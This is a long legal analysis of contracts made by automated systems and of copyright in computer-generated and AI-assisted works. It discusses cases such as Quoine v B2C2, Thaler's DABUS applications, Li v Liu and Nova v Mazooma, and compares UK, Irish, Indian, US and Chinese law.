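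Article 12 of the United Nations convention on electronic communications in international contracts, adopted in 2005, prevents a court from refusing to enforce a contract solely because no human reviewed what the automated systems did or the contract that resulted. It leaves other objections to national law. The convention's separate rule on errors protects a person who mistypes something when dealing with a machine, but it does not help when two machines produce an absurd contract by themselves.

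### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

Two machines did that in Singapore on 19 April 2017. Quoine ran an exchange on which customers traded cryptocurrencies, and it also placed most of the standing offers to buy and sell that kept the market going. On 13 April it had changed some passwords and forgotten to update the program that placed those offers. The program stopped, and the list of available offers emptied over the following days.

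Two customers had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, to trade. As the list thinned out, Quoine's system calculated that they might not be able to repay, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. The remaining sellers included B2C2, a trading firm whose software had also run short of market prices. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price for that situation of 10 bitcoin for one ether, when the market price was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin. At the market price, it would have received about 12.

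Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. The Singapore Court of Appeal decided the case in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). The judges readily found that contracts existed. They cited a 2007 English case in which insurers had to honour policies that their software had issued automatically. That case had relied on Lord Denning's analysis of the ticket machine.

The difficulty was in applying the law of mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. Both rules depend on what somebody knew, and nobody at either firm knew about these trades until they were over.

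Four of the five judges answered by looking to the programmer's state of mind. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning that it always gave the same output for the same input, so they traced its output back to the person who had determined it. They asked whether Boonen, when he wrote the program, knew or should have known that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and whether he was acting to exploit such a mistake. They also considered anything that he or another person running the program learned before the trades. Otherwise a firm could discover a fault in the market and let its software keep profiting from it.

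Boonen passed the test because the trial judge had accepted that he chose the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and to protect his firm in unusual conditions, and that he had not thought in any detail about how a trade at that price might happen. The majority gave a further reason for rejecting the claim of mistake at common law, which was that the customers had been wrong about how reliably Quoine's platform would work, not about a term of the contract. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

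Lord Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market. The answer was clear from an email Boonen sent Quoine at 6:15 the next morning, headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". Lord Mance thought a court should be able to undo such a bargain if doing so would not harm third parties. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them do not accept every result of an obvious malfunction.

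The majority thought it artificial to imagine a conversation between traders who had deliberately chosen not to have one, while Lord Mance thought it artificial to judge a trade in 2017 by what a programmer had in mind when he wrote the software, without regard to the market that night. The majority's rule is more predictable, which traders who rely on a completed sale have good reason to want. But it comes close to protecting anyone who programs without thinking hard about what could go wrong.

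The majority also said that legislation might be more appropriate than court decisions if algorithmic trading came to need a fundamental redesign of the law. They said it did not need one yet.

### When nobody specified the behaviour

All the rulings that rely on the tool argument trace the machine's output to a person's choice. Sarony arranged the drapery, Ertel designed the process for the grids, and Boonen typed the number 10. Tracing output this way is much harder with a large language model, because its developers choose the training data and method but do not write its individual responses.

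The Singapore Court of Appeal defined a deterministic program as one that gives the same output for the same input, and explained this as meaning that the program does just what its programmer told it to do. These are different properties, and only the second makes the programmer's state of mind relevant. A trained model can have the first without the second. Engineers can in principle configure a language model to give the same reply to the same prompt every time, even though nobody chose that reply or knew what it would be.

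Suppose an AI trading agent, rather than Boonen's program, had asked for 10 bitcoin. No line of code would have contained that price, and nobody would have decided on it. A court could still ask what the agent's owner knew, since the majority's test includes the person running the program. But an owner who was asleep would know nothing, so a claim of mistake would nearly always fail. The trial judge anticipated this difficulty and expected the law on knowledge to develop further, particularly where a computer "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own".

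Lord Mance's test would be less affected by the change, because it doesn't depend on how the machine arrived at its price. But it works best when the error is obvious. Reasonable traders would agree that a price 250 times too high is a mistake, but they might disagree about one that is 20 per cent too high, and a court would then be guessing what they would have thought.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addressed the problem in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can choose to enact. Unless the parties have agreed on another method, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. When a system takes an action that the party using it could not reasonably have expected, the other party cannot rely on that action if it knew or should have known that the action was unexpected. This rule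 does not refer to programmers, which brings it closer to Lord Mance's approach than to the majority's and makes it usable for systems that learn.

A business that uses an unpredictable system will usually still be bound by the contracts the system makes, because contract law can attribute an act to someone who did not choose its content. But ordinary copyright law may give the same business no rights in what the system writes, because authorship depends on who chose the content. American and Chinese courts have since had to decide when copyright protects the output of generative AI.

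### Recent tests

The first disputes about conversational AI suggest that the outcome depends heavily on which ordinary rule a claimant can use. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline suggested, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay because it had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. The tribunal did not need to find that anyone had intended the answer or known of it.

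A claimant who did need to prove knowledge fared worse. In *Walters v OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, an American radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on several grounds. One was that Walters, as a public figure, had to show that the company knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and he had no evidence of either. A rule based on knowledge often cannot apply to a company that had no idea what its system would say, although a rule based on reasonable care can. A drafter looking for gaps could therefore start with rules that require knowledge.

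AI agents that act on other people's websites test the argument that a machine is merely its user's tool. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over a browser whose assistant can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Perplexity argued that the assistant acts for the customer and so has the customer's permission to be there. In March 2026 a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, finding it likely that the assistant entered accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's. That distinction would be hard to draw if the assistant were merely the customer's tool, like a pen or an ordinary browser. An appeals court later put the injunction on hold.

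Official advisers have become less confident that the courts can manage without new legislation. In 2021 the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on law reform, concluded that existing law could accommodate smart legal contracts, in which software carries out some or all of the terms. In July 2025 it published *AI and the Law*, a discussion paper about systems that act autonomously and adapt. The Commission made no proposals, but it warned that such systems could cause harm for which no person is liable and raised the possibility of giving some of them legal personality.

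## Defining machine output: the condition that there is no human author

Courts that treat a machine as a tool look for the person who used it. The British clause of 1988 covers only computer-generated works, meaning those that come from a computer "in circumstances such that there is no human author", so a judge has to look for a human author under the ordinary law of authorship before knowing whether the clause applies.

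### A definition by exclusion

The words "generated by computer" fit a large share of the pictures and texts that people now make, so whether a work meets the definition depends almost entirely on the words "no human author". The Act's only explanation of these words is its general rule that the author is the person who creates the work.

This condition spared the drafters from describing a machine, but it left the class of computer-generated works without a fixed boundary. If judges start to require more of authors, some works that used to have a human author will no longer have one. Those works become computer-generated even though neither the Act nor the way people make them has changed. British law has changed in this way since 1988.

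Whether a work counts as computer-generated affects how long copyright lasts and which moral rights apply. Suppose someone makes a picture in 2026 and dies in 2070. If that person is an ordinary author, copyright lasts until the end of 2140 and moral rights apply. If the picture is computer-generated, copyright lasts at most until the end of 2076 and the main moral rights do not apply. A claimant therefore has good reason to argue for human authorship and keep the clause as a fallback.

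It is also hard to prove that a work has no human author. Britain has no copyright register, and section 104 of the Act presumes that a person named as the author of a work is its author until somebody proves otherwise. The presumption applies to a person who signs an AI-made picture, and a defendant who wants to rebut it has to show what happened on the claimant's computer.

Mixed works cause a different problem, because the definition covers only works with no human author at all. If a designer paints a boat onto an AI-made seascape, the finished picture has a human author and falls outside the clause. On a strict reading, the AI-made part then has no protection, although the seascape might have had 50 years of protection if the designer had added nothing. A court could avoid this result by treating the original seascape as a separate work, but the Act gives no guidance on this.

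### What changes in Ireland and India

New Zealand and Hong Kong use the British wording. Ireland's definition instead requires an author who is "not an individual", meaning not a human being, so the two versions will usually lead to the same result. But the Irish wording implies that the work already has a non-human author, whereas under the British wording it has no author until the clause supplies one.

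Read literally, the Irish definition is circular. Section 21(f) makes the person who arranged for the work its author. If that person is a freelance cartographer, the author of the map is an individual, so the map is not computer-generated and section 21(f) no longer applies. If a company made the arrangements, the author is not an individual and the definition is met. Only companies could then use section 21(f), which the Irish parliament can hardly have intended. A court would probably avoid this result by ignoring section 21(f) when deciding whether the author is an individual.

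The Irish clause also covers recordings and films, which don't have to be original. An automatically generated film may have a producer but no director, and the clause could settle who its author is without the originality problem that texts and pictures raise.

India's Act does not define "computer-generated", so it does not expressly require that such a work have no human author. An Indian court could give the term its everyday meaning and apply it to a picture that an artist produces through careful prompting. The artist would be the author either way, as the creator of the picture or as the person who caused the computer to create it. Indian law would then lack the sharp line that British law draws between computer-generated works and works with a human author. But a court might instead adopt the British definition, which was six years old when India legislated, along with its difficulties.

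### How the British test of originality changed

In 1988 English judges considered a work original if it came from its author, was not a copy, and had taken enough skill, labour or judgement to produce. The standard was low enough that they had protected a list of football fixtures in 1959, betting coupons in 1964 and the *Daily Express* grids of random letters in 1985.

The clause seemed less strange when originality was judged by labour. A weather office that installed a program, fed it readings and checked its maps had put in labour, so a sympathetic judge might have found the maps original without finding that any person had drawn them.

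The change came from a Danish dispute about another automated process. Infopaq, a media-monitoring company, scanned newspapers, searched them for its customers' keywords and stored each keyword with the five words on either side. Danish publishers objected, and in 2009 the European Court of Justice held that copyright covers only a work that is "its author's own intellectual creation", and that even an 11-word extract might qualify. European directives already applied that test to software, databases and photographs. *Infopaq* extended it to works in general, and the ruling bound British courts because the UK was then an EU member.

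In later cases, the EU's Court of Justice explained that an author must make free and creative choices that give the work a personal touch. A work does not qualify for copyright if technical needs or rules leave no room for such choices. In 2012 the court applied this reasoning to football fixture lists and held that the labour and skill of working out who plays whom, and when, could not by themselves justify copyright.

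Some English judges continued to use the old test, and the Court of Appeal corrected one of them in *THJ v Sheridan* (2023). Andrew Mitchell had written a program for people who trade options, which are rights to buy or sell an asset at a set price. The program used market data to display tables beside a graph of the trader's possible profit and loss. Daniel Sheridan, who taught options trading, used it under a licence. After the two men fell out, Mitchell's company sued over charts that Sheridan had continued to show in his online classes.

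Both sides relied on the clause for computer-generated works. Mitchell's side claimed that he was the author under section 9(3) because he had written the software. Sheridan's side replied that the charts were not original and that, if they were, the user had made the necessary arrangements by choosing which option to display and over what period.

The trial judge found enough "skill and labour" in the charts. Lord Justice Arnold held that a more demanding European test had replaced the "skill and labour" test, but he reached the same result under it. Mitchell had decided where to put each component, what to include in the menu, and which fonts and colours to use. These choices showed little creativity, so only a close copy would infringe the copyright.

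By the time of the appeal, both sides accepted that Mitchell was the author if the charts were original, so the Court of Appeal did not need to decide anything about section 9(3). Goold points out that the approved list of issues for the trial had expressly included authorship under that section, and that neither court discussed it.

The court did not discuss the clause, but its ruling narrows the clause's scope. Software plotted the particular chart shown in Sheridan's class from market prices, much as a 1980s program plotted a weather map from pressure readings. If a designer's choice of layout and colour gives such a chart a human author, many of the maps that worried the lobbyists of the 1980s had one too. That author's copyright would protect the look of the map, but probably not the position of the lines, which is the part a rival forecaster would want. The evidence was also thin and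 one-sided, since nobody had asked Mitchell whether technical constraints had dictated his layout.

### Can a work be original and have no author?

The change to the European test brought more works within the definition of a computer-generated work but made it harder for any of them to qualify for copyright. The letters in the *Express* grids were random, so the grids probably have no human author under the current test and meet the definition. But for the same reason they are nobody's intellectual creation, so they are not original and have no copyright.

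Goold argues that the contradiction was there from the start. In his view, originality requires a human author, and section 9(3) applies only to kinds of work that must be original. A computer-generated work would therefore need a human author to be protected, but then it would not be computer-generated. Whoever supplied the originality could claim ordinary copyright, with its longer term and moral rights, so section 9(3) would be pointless.

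He considers whether the clause might be an exception to originality, like the rules for sound recordings, and finds little support in the text. Parliament placed the clause among the rules on authorship, limited it to literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works, and added no new category to the list of protected works in section 1. He also rejects redefining "original" as "new" or "not copied" for these works alone. The Act already uses a "not copied" rule for recordings and films, and keeps it separate from originality.

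Goold thinks the clause would be a bad exception to the originality requirement even if a court treated it as one. The requirement keeps trivial material free for everyone to use, so exceptions need a reason, such as the heavy investment that goes into some databases or a performer's personal stake in a performance. He finds no sign that the market would produce too few computer-generated works without copyright, and AI keeps making them cheaper.

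His logic is hard to fault under the European test, but part of his historical evidence is weak. He cites the White Paper of April 1986, which ruled out protection for such works, but ministers had dropped that position by the time they introduced the Bill. When Lord Beaverbrook explained the moral rights amendments, he assumed that the copyright owner would have made no creative effort. Parliament seems to have meant to protect works without human creativity, but it left in place a condition that now requires it.

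The UK government accepts the apparent contradiction, but thinks a court is unlikely to hold that the clause can never apply, because Parliament clearly intended it to have some effect. Judges generally avoid reading a provision as meaningless. They also have some freedom here, because Lord Justice Arnold said that the originality requirement must follow the European directive "so far as possible", and since the start of 2024 EU law no longer overrides a British statute that conflicts with it.

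The government admits that it does not know how a court would define a work that is original and wholly machine-made. A court could imagine that a person had made the same picture and ask whether it would then be original. Almost any detailed AI picture would pass this test, because it looks like the result of choices about composition, light and colour. A court could instead protect whatever is not a copy, but that would protect nearly as much. Either method would give the clause an effect, but only by abandoning the filter that Goold wants to keep. A judge might well hesitate to do that for a provision that the government proposes to repeal.

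The drafters could have avoided the conflict in 1988 by stating in the same clause what a computer-generated work must have instead of originality. The database right does this by requiring substantial investment.

### Originality in the other four countries

The conflict is not equally sharp everywhere, because the five countries no longer share a test.

Ireland is still in the EU and must apply the European test. Its courts also have less freedom than British courts to keep the clause in effect, because EU law prevails over an Irish statute. The UK government thinks wholly AI-generated output is unlikely to have copyright in the EU. If that is right, the Irish clause may give no protection to texts, pictures and tunes.

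New Zealand kept the older approach. In *Henkel v Holdfast* (2006) its Supreme Court held that a work must originate from its author and involve more than minimal skill and labour. More users of AI would count as human authors under this test than under the European one, so the clause would cover fewer works. The case for treating a work that nobody laboured over as original is stronger in New Zealand than in Britain, because New Zealand's statute defines an unoriginal work in terms of copying, so "original" could plausibly mean "not copied". However, the court's reference to skill and labour counts against that reading.

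Hong Kong's courts also follow the older English approach, and European decisions have never bound them. In 2024 the Hong Kong government took the view that its existing clause was flexible enough to cover AI-generated works. That is a reasonable reading of the definition, but it doesn't settle whose skill and labour would make such a work original. A user whose efforts count looks like an ordinary author and doesn't need the clause, but if nobody's efforts count, the work fails the originality test. Hong Kong therefore has a milder form of the British problem, and no court there has decided the point on which the government's view depends.

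India chose a standard between the two. In *Eastern Book Company v D.B. Modak* (2007), a publisher of law reports claimed copyright in its edited versions of court judgments. The Supreme Court held that labour and expense were not enough, and required skill and judgement with at least a little creativity. Correcting spelling mistakes did not qualify, but dividing a judgment into paragraphs by legal topic did. A person who prompts an AI system with some care could probably meet that standard, but someone who types three words probably could not, even if they plainly "cause[] the work to be created".

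### When a prompt makes someone an author

All five laws leave open how much a person must do to count as the author. The fullest answers come from the United States and China, which have had to decide this under ordinary copyright law.

The best-known American case did not draw the line between works with a human author and works without one. In 2019 Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, naming his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as the author and himself only as the owner. The Copyright Office refused, citing the Supreme Court's decision about Sarony's photograph of Oscar Wilde.

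In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the D.C. Circuit upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register a work that listed a machine as its author. The court relied on several features of American copyright law. Copyright belongs to the author from the moment of creation, and a machine can't own property. The term depends on the author's life, some of the author's rights pass to a spouse and children, and a transfer needs a signature. Joint authors must intend to combine their work. No single feature was decisive, since a person without children can be an author, but the court concluded from them together that Congress meant a human being.

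The British drafters had dealt with several of these features by giving computer-generated works a fixed term, an owner and no moral rights. The American court's reasoning therefore shows only that the American statute does not protect such works, not that no statute could.

Under American copyright law, employers are "considered the author" of what their staff create. Thaler claimed authorship on that basis, arguing that the machine was his employee. The D.C. Circuit answered that the rule only passes on the authorship of a work that a human first created.

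Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine. He had told the Copyright Office the opposite, and the court held that he had raised the point too late. The decision therefore covers a work that its owner describes as wholly machine-made, and few future applicants will describe their work that way. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case on 2 March 2026, but Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes that the Court could still consider human authorship in a later case.

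The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) deals with the more common case of a person who writes prompts. It concludes that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give the user enough control over the output, because the system has to interpret the instructions and the same prompt can produce many different pictures. The Office compares repeatedly revising a prompt to "re-rolling the dice" (quoted in the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report*) and does not treat choosing a preferred result as creating it.

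The Office applied this approach to a picture by Jason Allen that had won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. Allen had used at least 624 prompts, according to IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025), but the Office still required him to give up any claim to the AI-generated parts. He declined, the Office refused registration, and he sued.

Photography is a counter-example. A wildlife photographer may take 600 shots, control neither the animal nor the weather, and still own copyright in the one they keep. The Office answers that the issue is "the degree of human control, rather than the predictability of the outcome". The photographer decides the position, framing and moment of each shot. A person who prompts is more like a client who sends an illustrator 600 notes, which does not make the client an author. This comparison is persuasive for short prompts, but weaker for a long prompt that specifies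 the position, colour and lighting of every object, because such a prompt may leave the system few expressive choices.

The Office left room to change its position, stating that a "different conclusion may be called for" if tools give users more control over the expressive elements (reported in Ballard Spahr, 2025). The American line between AI-assisted and machine-made works therefore depends partly on what the tools can do, although this is not in any statute.

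Chinese courts have been more willing to find an author. In the Beijing Internet Court's *Li v. Liu* (2023), Li had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a photograph-like portrait of a young woman. Liu, a blogger, used the image without permission to illustrate a poem, and Li sued for an apology and 5,000 yuan.

Li reconstructed the process for the court. Li first chose two downloadable models and wrote a prompt that covered the subject's face and hair, the setting, the light and the type of film. Li added a long list of things to keep out of the picture, nearly all of it copied from an online forum, and set technical values such as the image's height and a random seed, the number from which the software starts. Li then reduced the influence of one model, lowered the seed by one and added a few words such as "shy" and "cool pose". The dispute was over the fourth picture.

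The court held that Li was the author and awarded 500 yuan. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Beijing Internet Court Grants Copyright to AI-Generated Image for the First Time* (2024) explains that the court found originality in Li's personal choices and aesthetic judgement, both in selecting the prompts and settings and in refining the result.

Li did far less than Allen but obtained more protection. Some of Li's steps are also doubtful evidence of creativity. Lowering the seed from 2692150200 to 2692150199, for example, changes the picture in a way nobody can predict. The court's own inspection confirmed that different prompts and settings produced different pictures, which shows that Li influenced the result. That influence would not be enough for the US Copyright Office, which requires the user to have determined the expression.

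The gap between the two countries has since narrowed. A court in Zhangjiagang refused to protect AI-made pictures of butterfly-shaped chairs. Technology's Legal Edge's *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (2025) says the claimant could not document any distinctive choices or changes to the initial output. In a dispute over a picture of a cat pendant, the Beijing Internet Court held that claimants must explain their creative thinking, the content of their prompts, and how they selected and altered the results, according to National Law Review's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence*. The claimant had no original records and, according to Linklaters' *Documentation of creative processes is crucial to claim copyright*, offered only reconstructions made during the lawsuit.

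Li had also relied on a reconstruction, so the rule on evidence has become stricter. It puts the burden on the person who can most easily keep a record, which is more sensible than the British presumption in favour of whoever signed the picture.

The UK government describes the Chinese disputes as claims to copyright in computer-generated works. But in the successful claims, the court found a human author, so in British terms the pictures were AI-assisted. Whether a picture counts as computer-generated depends on the test of authorship, so countries with different tests can classify the same picture differently.

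### One picture made in four ways

Suppose a user wants a picture of a lighthouse in a storm, and four methods happen to produce the same image. The table gives the likely result for each method.

| Method | UK | India | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One short prompt | No human author; 50 years if the clause works, otherwise nothing. Open | User might have copyright. Open | No copyright. Near certain | Probably no copyright. Fairly certain |
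| Several hundred revised prompts | User may be an ordinary author; if not, as for a short prompt. Open | User probably has copyright. Untested | No copyright in the output. Firm Office policy, less settled in court | User probably has copyright, given good records. Fairly certain |
| Prompt plus creative hand editing | Copyright in the editing. Near certain. The rest is open | Copyright in at least the editing. Likely | Copyright in the editing only. Near certain | User probably has copyright, given good records. Fairly certain |
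| Unattended agent | No human author; 50 years if the clause works, otherwise nothing. Open | Owner may have "caused" it, but originality is doubtful. Very uncertain | No copyright. Near certain | Probably no copyright. Fairly certain |

The user's prompt, "A lighthouse in a storm", is an idea, and copyright does not protect ideas. The system chooses the angle, the colours and the shape of the waves. In Britain this makes the picture computer-generated, but that category conflicts with the originality requirement, so no one can say with confidence whether any copyright exists. In India the user has clearly caused the picture to exist, but it is uncertain whether five words show the skill, judgement and small degree of creativity that *Modak* requires.

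A user who wrote several hundred prompts may have rejected one sky as too calm, moved the lighthouse to the left and asked for a colder light. A British court could treat these as free and creative choices. In *Painer*, a 2011 European case about portrait photographs, the judges counted choices made before, during and after taking the picture, including selecting the final shot. But a British judge might equally adopt the American view that the user was accepting the machine's choices. The same user could have copyright for life plus 70 years, for 50 years, or not at all.

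The legal outcome is most predictable when the user edits the image by hand. If the user repaints the sky and adds a ship, all four countries would probably protect those changes. A Chinese court has ruled for a claimant who edited an AI image with ordinary software, and the UK government reports that the US Copyright Office has registered hundreds of works containing AI material. In the United States, the applicant must disclose any substantial AI-generated part, and a rival could lawfully copy the untouched lighthouse. The editing also has to be creative. Cropping the picture or removing a speck would not change its copyright status.

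An AI agent working unattended fits the British definition best. Suppose the owner of an online shop tells an agent to keep the site supplied with attractive pictures. Weeks later, while the owner is asleep, the agent decides on a lighthouse, writes its own prompts, compares the results and publishes one, so no person has chosen even the subject. The picture clearly has no copyright under American law, because *Thaler* covers works with no human contribution. Chinese courts are likely to agree, because they look for a person's intellectual effort. Whether it has copyright is much less certain in Britain and India, which legislated for machine-made works. If a British court found that it did, the court would still have to decide whether the shop owner or the company that built the agent had made the arrangements for it.

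## Naming the responsible person: who arranges or causes the work

Each of the five laws assigns an author to a work that has no human one. In Britain, Ireland, New Zealand and Hong Kong, the author is whoever arranged for the work's creation, and in India it is whoever caused the work to be created. Either test is easy to apply when one person builds the machine, runs it and wants the result, but difficult when different firms do these things.

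### What the arrangements test rewards

The British formula came from the rule for sound recordings and films, which rewards investment, and it still applies to both. The Act now names "the producer" as the author of a recording, but it defines the producer as the person who undertakes the arrangements necessary for making it.

In *Slater v Wimmer* (2012), an English court applied the formula to film of a skydive over Everest. The judge held that the producer was the skydiver who had organised and paid for the venture. The cameraman who shot the film was its director, a separate role with its own share of the copyright.

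If a court treated a computer-generated picture in the same way, it would look for whoever decided to have the picture made, paid for the system and bore the risk that the result would be useless. Skill in drawing or programming would not matter. This fits Lord Beaverbrook's 1988 explanation that the arranger would have made no creative effort. But the only English judge to apply the clause gave different reasons.

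### The pool game

Pocket Money was a coin-operated pool game. The player paid £1, turned a knob to aim the cue, and pressed a button to shoot while a power gauge rose and fell. Potting blue balls added money to a purse, hitting a ball marked with a skull and crossbones could halve it, and a final trick shot decided what the player won. Nova Productions showed the game at a London trade fair in January 2002 and took orders worth more than £2 million in six months.

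Nova sued over two rival pool games, Jackpot Pool and Trick Shot, and the case came to trial in 2005. Part of its claim concerned the pictures on the screen. David Jones, one of Nova's two directors, had drawn the graphics for Nova's game in Photoshop and saved them as bitmap files, so he was their author in the ordinary way. It was less clear who had authored the frames that the player saw. For each frame, the program laid images of the balls and cue over an image of the table, choosing from stored pictures of the cue at many different angles. A rapid series of frames made the cue appear to move. Jones had supplied the images and the rules for combining them, but had not composed each frame himself.

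In *Nova Productions Ltd v Mazooma Games Ltd & Ors* (2006), Mr Justice Kitchin treated the frames as artistic works created either by Jones or by his program. He did not need to decide which. Even if the program had created them, Jones was the author under section 9(3), because he had devised the appearance of the game's elements and the logic that generated each frame, and had written the program. *Computer software copyright*, a summary by the law firm CMS, says that each frame was a computer-generated work, but the judge did not decide that.

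Kitchin held that the player's input was not artistic and that the player had undertaken none of the necessary arrangements: "All he has done is to play the game." The player did have some claim too, since turning the knob moved the cue on the screen and no two games produced the same sequence of frames.

Jones was surely the right choice for an arcade game, since a player could only produce frames that his rules allowed. The reasons given are less satisfactory, because they concern design and programming, whereas the formula comes from a rule that rewards organisation and money. Nova's other director, Peter Robinson, handled the commercial side of the business, and in a film company he would have looked more like the producer. Nobody seems to have argued that Robinson or the company was the author. The defendants did not dispute that the frames were artistic works, and Kitchin assumed for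 this part of the judgment that Jones had done all the creative work.

Nova still lost, and the Court of Appeal dismissed its appeal in March 2007. According to SCL's *Pool Cues and Computer Games*, the judges found the visual similarities either obvious and unoriginal or too general to count, and they distinguished copying a program's output from copying its code. Because the appeal was about copying, the court had no reason to examine who had made the arrangements. English guidance on the test for computer-generated works therefore consists of two short paragraphs on a point that did not affect the result.

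### Thaler's picture in India

India's causation test had even less behind it until 2026. In May 2022 Stephen Thaler applied to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, the picture that the US Copyright Office had refused to register. He named his AI system DABUS as the author and himself as the owner. (On the American form he had credited the Creativity Machine.)

The Indian Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Order* (2026), dated 31 August, gives Thaler's account of how the picture was made. He trained DABUS on photographs he had taken, along with selected thesaurus entries and English sentences, and wrote brief descriptions linking the words to the pictures. The system then disturbed its own internal activity to produce many candidate patterns, reinforced the ones that stood out, and converted one into an image. Nobody typed a prompt or intervened at that stage.

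The Registrar of Copyrights, Unnat Pandit, held that the picture was original because there was no evidence that it copied an earlier work, and its arrangement of forms and colours showed the small degree of creativity that the Supreme Court required in *Modak*. The Registrar treated originality as a question about the picture and authorship as a separate question about people, so the author did not need to have chosen every detail. This avoids the contradiction that Goold sees in the British clause. But in May the same office had objected that *Modak* required creativity from human intellectual effort, and nobody defended that objection at the hearings. The senior advocate whom the Registrar appointed as an independent adviser agreed with Thaler that the picture was original. A court that hears both sides might be harder to persuade of its originality.

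Thaler argued that DABUS was the "immediate and operative cause" of the picture and that he was only an earlier one. The Registrar replied that the Act does not distinguish immediate causes from remote ones, and that "autonomy in execution is not synonymous with conception of a work". Thaler had built and configured the system, supplied its material and started the process that led to the picture. No other person had done any of those things, so he had caused the work.

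DABUS could not be the author because it is not a legal person. Thaler's side first compared it to a company or a Hindu deity, both of which can be legal persons in India, but later accepted that DABUS could not own or transfer property. This also undermined Thaler's claim to be the owner, because DABUS could not transfer a copyright to him that it could not own.

Thaler could have fixed his application by changing one entry on the form. At the hearing on 24 June, the Registrar invited him to name himself as the author. He would agree only if the register also recognised DABUS as the generator, so the Registrar rejected the application. The order leaves him free to seek registration naming the correct author.

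### How far causation reaches

The order does not make every AI developer an author, because owning or designing a system does not mean causing everything it produces. *DABUS Denied Copyright Authorship in India*, a guide from the Indian law firm Intepat, stresses that the person must be linked to the particular work.

The Indian Copyright Office's order is less clear about how strong that link must be. One passage defines the person who causes a work as whoever is responsible for its coming into existence, which would cover almost anyone who starts a machine on purpose. A later passage is much stricter. It requires creative control over the particular work and "proximate and material arrangements" for making it, bringing back the British word "arrangements". The Registrar also wrote that creative control was only a descriptive aid and not an extra requirement, which is hard to reconcile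 with the later passage.

The Registrar took "effective cause" from American decisions, including the one on Sarony's portrait of Oscar Wilde, while saying that they were not binding. The phrase goes back to *Nottage v Jackson*, an English case about a photograph of a cricket team, in which the judges preferred the employee who took the picture to the studio owners who had arranged the sitting. On that reading, a causation test could favour the person whom the arrangements test would pass over.

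Thaler had also argued from the rule for films that an author need not be human, since a company can be the author of a film. The Registrar answered that each entry in the Act's list of authors is independent of the others, and that the reasons for choosing a film's producer do not apply to computer-generated works. The British clause, by contrast, uses the same wording as the rule for producers, so an Indian court that followed the Registrar would have less reason than a British court to ask who had paid for the work.

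Thyagarajan reports in *Delhi High Court to examine whether AI can be recognised as author* that the court issued notice of Thaler's appeal on 26 November 2026, asking for a response, and listed the next hearing for March 2027. The judge may say little about how to choose between a developer and a user, because the dispute is over naming DABUS as author and Thaler was both developer and user.

Mishra (2026), in *Who owns the machine's imagination?*, says that the Copyright Office briefly registered an AI tool called RAGHAV as co-author of an earlier AI-assisted artwork with Ankit Sahni, one of Thaler's lawyers, then withdrew the tool's status and left Sahni as sole author. Mishra, an Indian advocate, infers that a human must exercise enough skill and judgement to be the true creative cause. That may be right, but the episode is better evidence that the Office changed its position on machine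 authorship than of what a person must do to cause a work.

### From the programmer to the user

In 2006 the person who made the arrangements was taken to be the programmer. The UK government wrote in 2026 that, when a general-purpose AI system responds to a prompt, the author "will usually be the person who inputted the prompt". It cited no case for this view, and Parliament had not changed the clause since 2006.

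The shift happened mostly because the machines changed. Jones had decided in advance nearly everything that could appear on the screen, much as the programmer in *Quoine* had decided the price, but the developer of an image generator leaves the subject to the user. The clause refers to the arrangements necessary for "the work", which naturally means the particular picture, and nobody had that picture in mind until the user asked for it.

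However, the player of Pocket Money also set off a sequence of images that would not otherwise have existed. Unlike the player, someone who types "a lighthouse" has chosen a subject, but they have organised and invested almost nothing. The user is a good candidate for the responsible person mainly because the other candidates are often worse.

A developer's claim rests on money and effort. Training a leading model costs far more than any user will ever spend on it, and without the model there would be no picture. The law firm A&O Shearman points out in *Ownership of AI-generated content in the UK* (2024) that developers also choose the training data, fine-tune the model and may write standing instructions, all of which can affect the output. The firm is discussing ordinary authorship, but these acts are also arrangements in any normal sense of the word. But developers already charge for their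 systems, so a 50-year right in every customer's pictures would be a second reward, and OpenAI has told the UK government that it does "not claim copyright over generated outputs".

A deployer, a firm that turns somebody else's model into a service, often sits between the developer and the user. The UK government describes British start-ups that take a base model, often a foreign one, and fine-tune it on specialist data or add components for a particular task. For example, customers of a greetings-card app might pick "birthday" and "cat" from a menu, while hidden instructions determine the layout, the drawing style and the tone of the verse. The deployer resembles Jones and the customer resembles the player, so a court that followed *Nova* should probably name the deployer as the responsible person.

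The practical arguments favour the user. The user knows that the picture exists, decides whether to keep it, and is easier to link to it than a developer on another continent. Making developers the authors would also give a few companies the rights in pictures made by millions of people. These are good reasons for the government's answer when the user has an open text box and a general-purpose model. They are weaker for the card app, so the government's qualifier "usually" is important.

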